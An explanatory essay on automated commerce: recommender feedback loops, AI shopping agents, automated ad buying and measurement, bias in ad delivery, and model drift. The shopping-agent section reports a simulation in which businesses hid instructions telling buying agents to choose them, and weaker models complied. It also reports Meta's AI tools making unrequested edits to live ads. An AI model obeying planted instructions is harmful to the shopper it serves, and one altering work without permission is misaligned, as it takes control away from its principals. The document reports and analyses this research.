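The software gets fast feedback only on the products it shows. Suppose two jackets are equally good, and 400 shoppers see each one. By luck, 12 buy the first and 8 buy the second. The software estimates that 3% of shoppers will buy the first and 2% will buy the second, and then shows only the first. The second jacket's estimate never changes, because no new shopper sees it. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data it later learns from.

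*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) used Amazon purchase data to simulate such loops with many kinds of recommender. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of products, but with most recommenders, total demand became more concentrated on a few items. Both can happen at once. For example, ten shoppers might each start by buying two products that nobody else buys. After following recommendations, each buys four, three of which are the same bestsellers for everyone. Each person's range has doubled, but three products now make up 75% of sales.

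Concentration isn't always bad. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, notes that a loop can bring a good product to more people, but that it is hard to tell whether quality or the system made the product popular. Concentration also isn't inevitable. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that Netflix's current recommender spreads viewing over more titles than either matrix factorisation or a popularity list would. Titles of middling popularity gain most from the targeting, while very niche ones gain less.

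A shopper loses almost nothing if the software hides one of two equally good jackets, but the hidden jacket's maker may lose most of its sales. The shop won't see this in its figures, because its total sales stay the same. So whether recommendation on a large marketplace counts as "low harm" depends partly on whether harm to sellers is included. Exploration reduces the problem. For example, a marketplace could reserve a small share of its recommendation slots for products it has little data on.

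### What clicks leave out

Even for the products it shows, the software may learn from the wrong response. Suppose 3% of shoppers buy a jacket that looks good in photographs, but half of them return it. Another jacket sells to 2.5%, and only a tenth of those buyers return it. Ranking by purchases favours the first jacket, although more shoppers keep the second (2.25% against 1.5%). The store has good reason to use return data, since it pays for many of the returns, but the data arrives weeks after the click.

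Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a new ranking saves 99 out of every 100 shoppers time worth five cents each, but leads the hundredth, a compulsive shopper, to lose $4 on things she regrets buying. The average gain is about one cent per shopper, so the new ranking looks better. Sales figures make it look better still, because they count her regretted purchases as successes.

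Dangerous products are harder to detect through feedback. Shoppers may buy a cheap phone charger in large numbers because they cannot see that it is unsafe. If it starts a fire for one buyer in 20,000, a test in which 53,000 people see it and 3% buy it would probably include no fires. The store needs to check the charger before the software ranks it, and that one check covers every later recommendation of the charger.

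### Why social-media feeds are different

Much of the concern about recommenders comes from social media, and that evidence does not fully apply to shops. A purchase costs money, and a dissatisfied customer can return it. A video feed is usually free, so the platform has no refunds to show when viewers regret the time they spent watching.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large experiment on a short-video platform that wanted people to stay up less. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest, but only for randomly chosen users. During the campaign week, these users' late-night viewing rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

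The researchers think the campaign worked as forced exploration. The recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had too little data to correct itself. The campaign supplied that data, and the software kept recommending similar videos afterwards. Luo and colleagues regard this as a better match between videos and viewers. But the campaign failed to achieve its own aim, and viewing time alone doesn't show whether viewers would consider the result a better match or a failure.

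A shop's promotions might have similar side effects. If a merchandiser puts a jacket at the top for a week, the clicks it gets may keep affecting the ranking long after the promotion ends. A lasting rise in jacket sales is much less worrying than lasting sleep loss, but she should still keep a comparison group and continue measuring for some weeks, as the researchers did.

### The Digital Services Act

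A product recommendation rarely affects one person enough to trigger the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act instead regulates the recommender as a whole. Online platforms, including marketplaces that list other sellers' goods, must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change those factors. The smallest firms are exempt, and a store that sells only its own stock generally doesn't count as a platform.

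Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. They do not need a person to approve individual recommendations, but at least once a year they must assess how their design and algorithms contribute to serious risks, such as the spread of illegal products or harm to children, and take reasonable measures against those risks.

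In May 2026, the European Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-founded marketplace, €200 million in the first big test of the Digital Services Act for online shopping. Temu's risk assessment relied on general information about online retail rather than evidence about its own service, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission concluded that EU shoppers were very likely to come across illegal items on Temu. Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* adds that Temu had not adequately assessed whether its recommenders and influencer promotions could spread illegal products further.

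The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that in October the Commission accepted a plan under which Temu will examine this question and measure whether its remedies work. In November the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's safeguards were ineffective. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu asked sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products. It had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritize them for physical checks.

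The case supports regulating the whole system, because a person approving recommendations one at a time could not tell from a picture whether a toy was safe, which a test report can show. The case also shows a weakness of this approach, since a platform can submit an assessment too general to be of much use to regulators, and shoppers remain at risk while the dispute continues.

### When the software also chooses and pays

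AI shopping agents can search for products, compare them, pick one and sometimes pay for it. If an agent buys a bad product, the shopper has to notice and return it, rather than just ignore a suggestion.

There is a case for letting the agent choose. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) compares an assistant that shortlists the two best products with an agent that buys the best one. In its model, people comparing two products can give too much weight to whichever difference stands out, and the agent avoids that mistake. Whether shoppers end up better off depends on how sellers change their prices in response. The model also assumes that the AI has accurate information about what each shopper would pay for quality and chooses accordingly, but in experiments, real agents' choices show distortions of their own.

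Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They asked AI models to buy something suitable for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The table shows the estimated effect of three changes on a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
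|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models also favoured products in the top row. Moving a product from the bottom-right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the models to ignore position had little effect. An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a new version can replace one bias with another. The agents also never chose some brands of stapler. If many shoppers used the same agent, those brands could lose nearly all their sales.

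Sellers can exploit these habits. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which AI model was shopping. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such influence in money. They showed models two closely matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The sentence is worth that price increase to the seller. The table gives results for headphones from an audit of 113,472 trials.

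| Sentence in the description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

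On a $130 pair of headphones, the bestseller claim would let a seller charge GPT-4o's user about $17 more. Paying extra for a bestseller may be sensible if popularity is a sign of quality. It is harder to defend in the last row, where both sentences state the same fact. Claude Sonnet's figures are low partly because it reacts strongly to price. At equal prices, it still preferred the product that experts recommended.

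Agents may also fail to compare offers at all. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents negotiated with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. Seeing 100 search results instead of three made outcomes worse, by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some businesses hid instructions in their descriptions telling agents to choose them. These businesses often received all of the payments from weaker models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the instructions almost completely.

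That last result suggests that better models can fix some of these problems. Most of the models in the three experiments were well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The experiments also left out much of real shopping, such as detailed product pages and customers with particular tastes.

Delegating shopping to an agent can also reveal how much the shopper is willing to pay. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buying agent received a written profile of its customer. The seller's side could infer the customer's willingness to pay almost exactly from the agent's conversation alone. The researchers argue that better instructions to the agent cannot prevent this, because the agent has to express the customer's preferences to shop on the customer's behalf.

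### What shoppers still approve

Several current products keep a person involved at the moment of payment. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) reports that agents can now fill in a checkout at shops that use Shopify's software, but can place the order only after the buyer confirms it. Amazon's Alexa, by contrast, can track an item and buy it automatically when the price falls, according to *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature* (Godwin, 2026). The shopper has already chosen the item and the condition, so the software decides little more than when to buy. Retailers disagree about how much outside agents may do, and Amazon blocks them, according to *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026).

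Approval costs much less here than it does for recommendations. If confirming an order takes ten seconds and the shopper's time is worth $20 an hour, each confirmation costs about six cents. That pays for itself if it prevents one $10 mistake in every 180 purchases. Bansal and colleagues also favour keeping people in control of high-stakes transactions.

But a confirmation screen mainly protects against mistakes the shopper can see, such as the wrong size or an unexpected delivery charge. She can't tell from it that the agent passed over a cheaper jacket because it was in the bottom row, just as a recruiter can't notice a good applicant the software left off the shortlist. Showing the two closest alternatives and their prices would give her a better chance of noticing, although the agent would still choose which alternatives she saw. None of the three experiments included a shopper who could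 refuse the purchase, so they don't show how many of the agents' poor choices a person would have stopped.

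## Automated ad buying and how well it works

An advertiser's software may buy thousands of ad slots a minute for about a cent each. That is too many for a person to approve one by one, and few advertisers still try. More recently, the big advertising platforms have also taken over choices that marketers used to make, such as who should see an ad and what it should look like. A bad purchase usually wastes about a cent, but the same systems also determine who sees ads for jobs and housing.

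### How the software buys one ad

Suppose the clothing store advertises running shoes and earns $40 on each pair before advertising costs. Someone opens a news site with space for an ad. While the page loads, an exchange sends advertisers some information about the page and the reader and offers them the chance to fill the space, which they call an impression.

The store's software predicts a 1.5% chance that this reader will click on the ad and a 2% chance that she will buy if she does. Its bid follows from a simple formula:

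bid = value of a sale × probability of a sale.

A click is therefore worth $40 × 2% = $0.80. Only 1.5% of such readers click, so the impression is worth $0.80 × 1.5%, or 1.2 cents. Two seconds of an employee's time at $20 an hour would cost almost as much.

An auction then sets the price. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so if the next bidder offers 0.9 cents, the store pays 0.9 cents for an impression worth 1.2 cents. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the software has to bid less than the impression is worth to make a profit. A bid of 0.9 cents makes 0.3 cents if it wins, so with a 60% chance of winning it makes an average of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 cents. A bid of 1.2 cents makes nothing even if it wins. Some platforms also consider the quality of the ad, so the highest bid doesn't always win.

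Finally, a pacing rule spreads the budget over the day. If the store has $500 to spend and full bids would use it up by early afternoon, the software multiplies every bid by the same factor, such as 0.7, so it bids $0.56 for a click worth $0.80. In a second-price auction, it buys only impressions that should return at least $1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7) per dollar spent. If the software has spent $300 instead of $250 by the time half the day's readers have come, it lowers the factor.

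The bids are only as accurate as the predictions behind them, and an auction makes prediction errors more expensive. Suppose a sale is worth $40 to the advertiser and every click has a 2% chance of producing one, but the software predicts 3% for half of the clicks and 1% for the rest. Its average prediction is correct, but it bids $1.20 for the first half and $0.40 for the second. If clicks cost $0.90, it buys only the ones it has overrated and loses an average of ten cents on each.

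### What the platforms now decide

Bidding is the oldest part of this automation. Advantage+, Meta's automated tools for Facebook and Instagram, also handles audience, placement, budget and the ad's images and text. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes an advertiser supplying an objective, a budget, a country and some images or text, after which Meta's software decides who sees which version, where and at what price. Most of what the advertiser enters about its audience is only a suggestion. In practice, location and minimum age are the main firm limits.

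A campaign counts as Advantage+ only if audience, placement and budget are all automated. If an advertiser excludes a single placement, such as Messenger, the whole campaign loses that status. This discourages the small corrections that a marketer with specific knowledge might want to make.

Google's Performance Max, launched in 2021, works in a similar way across Google's search results, YouTube, Gmail and other services. Amazon announced a comparable product in September 2026. Advertisers choose the products, creative and budget, and Amazon's AI handles the rest. However, another new Amazon product lets experienced buyers keep control of targeting and bidding (Shields, 2026, *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos*).

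Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026* cites a Wall Street Journal report that, by the end of 2026, a business would be able to submit a product image and a budget and have AI produce the whole campaign. Meta has come close to this. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) describes a suite, announced in June 2026, for which advertisers would need to provide only context and guidance. But in October, Meta was still adding the ability for its assistant to generate creative, update targeting and change budgets, according to *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026). Businesses still choose the goal and how much to spend.

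Many advertisers already use most of this automation. EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers* reports that spending on Meta's end-to-end AI campaigns reached an annual rate of $60 billion in 2025. Advantage+ is now on by default for advertisers seeking sales, leads or app downloads, so that figure is an imperfect measure of how much advertisers trust the automation.

Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, relays an Adweek report that Meta's tools had added links, translated text and generated images in live campaigns without advertisers requesting it. At least one agency, Exverus, pulled running ads to remove the changes. Under terms that took effect on October 30, 2026, advertisers are "solely responsible" for what these features produce, even when Meta switched them on. Advertisers therefore bear the cost of errors in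 software that Meta controls, and they have to keep turning off features they don't want.

### Agents with access to the account

The big platforms have also been opening advertisers' accounts to outside AI agents, such as Claude and ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software. Google released the first such connection in October 2025. By November 2026, seven large platforms had official connections and Pinterest had announced one, according to *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026). An agent with read access can report that an ad is losing money, while one with write access can pause the ad or, on some platforms, move its budget elsewhere.

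The platforms differ widely in what agents may change.

| Platform | What an outside agent can change | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, links, videos and labels, but not campaigns, budgets, bids or keywords | A dry run before each change |
| X | Campaigns, targeting, bids and budgets | New campaigns start paused |
| Meta | Campaigns, ads and audiences, including deleting them | Advertisers can require approval or allow only reading |

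Google's entry describes the version released on November 2. Until then, its connection was read-only. Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets*, found that the new write tools were on by default while Google's guide still described the connection as read-only. An agency that had approved the connection because of that description could have given an AI agent more power than the agency intended.

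X's safeguard of starting new campaigns paused also does not guarantee human review. Rijo (2026), in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*, describes the paused start as a human checkpoint, but activating a campaign is one of the ten actions available to an agent. Unless the advertiser withholds that action or sets the agent to ask first, the agent could create a campaign and start it.

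Meta lets advertisers decide how much autonomy to give an AI agent. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) suggests starting an agent with read-only or approval-required rules and giving it more freedom as confidence grows. Meta's command-line tool creates ads in a paused state by default, but it can also run unattended with every confirmation prompt turned off, according to *Introducing Ads CLI* (Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues, 2026).

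The platforms' ad reviews don't replace the advertiser's approval. Under Meta's *Best Practices*, last updated in 2024, changing an ad's images, text or targeting triggers a review, but changing its bid, budget or schedule does not. If an agent adds a zero to a daily budget, this review won't catch it, so the advertiser needs its own spending limit.

Advertisers seem comfortable with much automation short of full autonomy. StackAdapt, which sells ad-buying software, commissioned a survey of 500 marketing professionals in May and June 2026. Rijo (2026) reports the results in *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds*.

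| What the AI does | Marketers comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Recommends actions | 90% |
| Prepares actions for a person to approve | 89% |
| Acts within rules that people set | 78% |
| Acts autonomously once its performance is proven | 50% |

Rijo infers that the remaining doubts are mainly about who is accountable for the outcome, since the last question already assumes good performance. That is plausible, but respondents may also have doubted that a platform's proof would be sound. Twelve percent said they ignore recommendations that seem timed to increase spending rather than results, and 42% complained that recommendations were generic or irrelevant. Only 6% said they almost always act on the recommendations. We can't tell whether the other 94% rely on the advice too little without knowing how good it was. StackAdapt also has a commercial interest in publicizing a gap in trust that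 its products might fill.

### Why reported sales mislead

The bid formula has a flaw that better predictions can't fix. It uses the chance that a person will buy after seeing the ad, but the ad is worth only as much as it raises that chance. Consider two people who might see the shoe ad:

| Person | Chance of buying with the ad | Chance without it | Value by the formula | Value the ad adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
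| Already has the shoes in her basket | 10% | 9.5% | $4.00 | $0.20 |
| Has never heard of the store | 2% | 0.5% | $0.80 | $0.60 |

The software would bid five times as much for the first person, even though the ad is three times as effective on the second. The platform's report would make this look like a success, because platforms typically credit an ad with any purchase that follows within a set period, such as seven days after a click. That count includes many people who would have bought anyway.

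A randomised holdout measures how many extra sales an ad causes. Suppose the store picks 200,000 people and randomly withholds the ad from half of them. Of the 100,000 who see it, 1,000 buy shoes, compared with 900 of the 100,000 who don't. The platform could report 1,000 sales, but the ad caused only about 100. If the campaign cost $10,000, the reported cost per sale is $10, but the real cost per extra sale is about $100. If the store earns $40 on each sale before advertising, it seems to have made a $30,000 profit from the campaign when it actually lost about $6,000.

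Some people in the first group never open a page where the ad could appear. The store must not drop them and compare only the people who saw the ad with the whole holdout group, because people who browse more may also shop more. It can instead compare the full groups, or have the platform record who in the holdout group would have seen the ad and compare those people with the people who did see it.

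The result is also uncertain, even with such large groups. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the extra sales runs from about 15 to 185, so each extra sale could have cost anywhere from $54 to more than $600. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 large experiments and found that the typical confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser could run a careful test and still not know whether the ads had made money.

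Platforms also offer A/B tests, which compare two ads, but the people who see each ad are often not chosen at random, as Braun and Schwartz (2025) explain in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*. The platform randomly splits the audience between the ads, but its software then chooses which people in each half actually see them. Suppose 4% of keen runners who see either ad buy the shoes, compared with 1% of everyone else. If the software shows the first ad mostly to runners (80%) and the second mostly to others (70%), 3.4% of people who see the first ad will buy, compared with 1.9% for the second. The store would conclude that the first ad is more persuasive, even though the two work equally well within each group.

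The result can still help a store decide which ad to run on that platform, because the same software will keep choosing the audience. It is a poor guide to choosing a billboard ad. A holdout group for each ad would at least show how many extra sales that ad produced among the people it reached.

According to Meta's *Ads MCP Server* documentation, an outside agent can create A/B tests and holdout studies, which Meta calls conversion lift studies. This could make good measurement cheaper, but an agent that manages a campaign shouldn't also choose how to judge the campaign's results. The advertiser can prevent this by choosing the outcome to measure and the length of the test before it starts.

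### What the experiments have found

Most figures for how well the new tools work come from the platforms. When Meta launched its automated shopping campaigns in 2022, it reported a 12% lower cost per purchase than advertisers' usual campaigns across 15 A/B tests. The purchase count may be accurate, but Rijo does not mention a holdout group that saw no ads, so the automated campaigns may partly have been better at finding people who were about to buy anyway. According to Campaign Asia, Meta has also reported a 22% improvement in return on ad spending for advertisers that use its AI tools. That figure is even harder to interpret because advertisers who adopt new tools may differ from those who don't.

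*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) provides the best evidence on the size of the measurement problem. It analysed 663 randomised experiments on Facebook, comparing the true effect of each campaign with what two statistical methods would have estimated without a holdout. Both methods could use more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, far more than an advertiser has. The table shows the median increase attributed to the ads.

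| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Machine-learning method | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method estimated the typical effect on final steps at nearly five times its true size. Moakler worked for Meta, so the study isn't fully independent, but its results are unfavorable to the industry's usual measurements.

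Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, reported experiments in which eBay turned off its search ads. When it stopped advertising on searches that included its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results. For other searches, eBay switched off its ads in a random set of American regions and estimated a return of −63%, or 37 cents back for each dollar spent. A conventional analysis without the experiment had suggested a return above 1,600%. The ads did influence new and occasional customers, but eBay spent most of the money advertising to regular ones.

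A small shoe store might get much better results from advertising than eBay did, because few companies were as well known as eBay. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) reports median increases of 17% in site visits and 8% in conversions (purchases or sign-ups) across 432 experiments on Google's display network. Whether an 8% increase is profitable depends on what the ads cost.

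There is also evidence that automated targeting itself helps. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues used experiments to estimate that the median cost of winning an extra customer would rise by roughly a third if Meta's software could no longer learn from purchases on advertisers' own sites. This study also had authors at Meta, but it counted only customers who would not have bought without the ads.

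These studies show that a firm can't tell from the platform's dashboard whether full automation beats a skilled buyer. Most of them predate Advantage+ in its current form, so they don't show which does better today. An advertiser could find out by randomly assigning some regions to the automated campaign, some to its usual one and some to no ads, then comparing total sales.

### Wasted money, bad sites and scams

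The most common harm is wasted money, and the advertiser bears most of the loss. An advertiser can usually afford to lose a few cents on a bad impression, but the losses add up. In its 2023 *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study*, the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade group, found that 15% of the member spending it examined went to websites that exist mainly to show ads. These sites can do well on simple measures such as cost and whether the ad was visible on screen, so software that optimizes for those measures will keep buying from them.

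Bots make this worse because the software can count their clicks as interest and bid more for similar traffic. Rijo (2026), in *The week AI agents got the ad account*, cites figures showing that 75.6% of marketers reported losing money to bots, but only 5.3% had a dedicated system to detect them. These self-reports are a rough guide, especially if so few marketers can measure the problem. Giving the software data on completed purchases instead of clicks should help, since bots rarely buy anything.

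Automated buying can also put ads beside content that the advertiser would never choose to support. *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (Ahmad, Sen and colleagues, 2024) found that companies using automated ad platforms were about ten times as likely to have ads appear on misinformation websites as companies that didn't. The advertiser risks its reputation, and the public also loses if the money keeps those sites in business. Advertisers could prevent most of these placements by using a list of acceptable sites, without anyone having to approve each impression.

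Fraudulent ads are more serious because a single one can cost someone their savings. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud, and it charged many suspected advertisers below that threshold more for ads.

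Under such a threshold, if calibrated software gives each of 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent, all 100 may continue, even though about 90 of them are frauds. Banning them all would shut out about ten honest businesses. A platform that had to repay the victims would probably ban all 100 anyway, or pay someone to investigate them, but the people who respond to the ads bear most of the loss.

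### Shoes and jobs

Automated ad buying can turn a modest difference in predicted interest between two groups into the total exclusion of one. This is harmless when the ad is for shoes but can do serious damage when it is for a job. Suppose the software predicts that 1.5% of men and 1.2% of women will click on an ad for lumber work, and a click is worth $0.80. It will bid 1.2 cents to reach a man and 0.96 cents to reach a woman. If other advertisers are bidding 1.1 cents for everyone, only men will see the ad.

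In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether Facebook shows job ads to different groups even when the advertiser doesn't target them differently. They gave each ad the same budget and target audience, so any difference in who saw the ads came from their content and Facebook's delivery. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85% female, and taxi company ads reached one that was 75% Black. The researchers also ran ads with nearly transparent images, which software could detect but people couldn't see. Delivery was still skewed, which suggests that Facebook's software was using the images to choose who saw the ads before any users had reacted to them.

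Prices alone can skew who sees an ad. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, targeting both men and women. Over 20% more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were at least as likely to click. Other advertisers were paying more to reach women, so software that bought cheap impressions showed the ad to more men.

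In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested whether differences in qualifications could explain why job ads reached men and women unequally. They compared ads for pairs of jobs with similar requirements, such as delivering for Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers were mostly women. Facebook's delivery still followed the existing split between the sexes. LinkedIn's did not, so the skew isn't an unavoidable result of automation.

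A woman who doesn't see the shoe ad loses almost nothing, because she can find running shoes whenever she wants. But a job may have one opening and a closing date, and she can't apply for a vacancy she never hears about or complain about an ad she never saw. These losses also fall repeatedly on the same groups. The employer's figures look fine because the ad found plenty of applicants at a low price. Human approval of the ad wouldn't have helped, because a reviewer would have seen an ordinary picture, accurate text and a target audience that included everyone.

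The fix had to be made in the delivery system. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department over housing ads and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. As an ad runs, the system compares the people who have seen it with everyone the advertiser wanted to reach, and adjusts the bids to bring the two groups closer together. In the lumber example, raising the bid for women from 0.96 to 1.15 cents would be enough for them to see the ad. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the gap within 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race or ethnicity. Meta also extended the system to US ads for jobs and credit.

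Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with real ads in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. It reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed this because it measured only how evenly Meta delivered the housing ads, not how many people they reached. The researchers also tried an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost. Court supervision of the settlement was due to end in June 2026.

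## Whether autonomous systems fail when conditions change

Software that buys ads can respond to a change in prices within minutes, because it gets the results of thousands of auctions. A firm that lets software price houses may need months to learn that its offers were too high. In 2021 the property company Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars by overpaying for houses before it stopped buying them. Bader warns in his World Economic Forum article that firms that defer to AI become efficient in familiar conditions and fragile when the market changes. He gives no data for this, and the evidence is mixed, with some models failing within days of a shock and others staying accurate for years.

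### Three kinds of change

A prediction model learns from past inputs (*X*), such as a shopper's age and purchase history, and outcomes (*Y*), such as whether she buys. *P*(*X*) describes how common each input is, and *P*(*Y* given *X*) is the chance of an outcome for a particular input.

| What changes | Formal statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | *P*(*X*) changes, but *P*(*Y* given *X*) does not | The clothing store opens a branch in a student district |
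| The relation between inputs and outcomes (concept drift) | *P*(*Y* given *X*) changes | A rival closes, and the same shoppers buy more |
| The data, because of the system's own decisions (performative prediction) | The data follow *D*(θ), which depends on the model θ | The store emails a coupon to anyone who leaves a jacket in her basket, so shoppers start leaving jackets there |

Students at a store's new branch may behave just as they always did, so a perfect model would stay accurate there. A real model may have learned from too few students to predict them well, but the store can notice this immediately by comparing its new shoppers with its old ones. After a rival closes, the shoppers may look the same, and the store will learn only from its sales figures that they are buying more.

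Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on past data. Here the relevant quantity is

Risk(θ) = average of ℓ(*Z*; θ), with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ),

where *Z* is a case with its inputs and outcome, ℓ measures the error, and *D*(θ) is the data that appear once people use the model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that developers usually don't know *D*, so they cannot calculate this risk in advance.

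Economists have worried about this for much longer. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces related ideas to Morgenstern's 1928 work on economic forecasting. The best-known version is the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relation observed under one policy may disappear under another because people adjust to the new policy. Store coupons are a small example. Suppose 5% of shoppers who leave a jacket in their online cart come back by themselves, and 15% come back if the store emails them a discount. The software estimates that coupons triple sales and sends them to everyone. A year later, shoppers who would have paid full price are waiting for the email. The coupon still seems to bring people back, but much of the revenue it brings in comes from these shoppers.

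### When retraining settles down

Retraining a model on newer data can cope with some self-inflicted changes. Suppose the store gives a jacket more display space when it forecasts higher sales, so that

actual sales = 50 + 0.5 × forecast.

If the store forecasts 60, it sells 80. After retraining, it forecasts 80 and sells 90, and after retraining again, it forecasts 90 and sells 95. The forecasts approach 100, where forecast and sales are equal. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes the model. If sales were instead 50 + 1.2 × forecast, a forecast of 60 would lead to sales of 122, a forecast of 122 would lead to sales of 196, and the forecasts would keep rising with each retraining.

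Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, and γ and β describe the shape of the error function. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges when a one-unit rise in the forecast raises sales by less than one unit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), covers similar results for several firms that retrain at once, and for generative models trained partly on their own output. Retraining those generative models converges if their own output makes up a small enough share of the new training data.

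A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose a lender predicts that 10% of a group will default, charges them 8% interest, and 10% do default. If it had predicted 20% and charged 15%, the higher payments might have pushed defaults up to 20%. Either prediction would turn out to be accurate, so checking calibration wouldn't reveal that the lower one is better for the borrowers and possibly for the lender. The product recommendation loops described earlier have the same weakness.

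### When every error points the same way

A shift can be very expensive when it changes the base rate, which is how common an outcome is overall. Suppose a lender's software is calibrated when 10% of applicants default, and it gives one applicant a 0.20 chance of default. A recession then raises the base rate to 30%. Assume that nothing else changes, so people who default and people who repay each look the same on paper as they did before. Statisticians call this label shift. It changes *P*(*Y* given *X*), so the old scores are wrong.

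The correction is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 0.20 is odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. The new odds are

old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds) = 0.25 × (0.429 ÷ 0.111) = 0.96.

That is a probability of 0.96 ÷ 1.96, or about 0.49. The applicant's chance of default has more than doubled, but the software still displays 0.20.

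Suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $3,000. Lending is profitable when the chance of default is below 25%, so the software approves everyone who scores under 0.25. After the recession, applicants who score about 0.08 have a 25% chance of default. The software's only mistakes are therefore approving everyone who scores between about 0.08 and 0.25.

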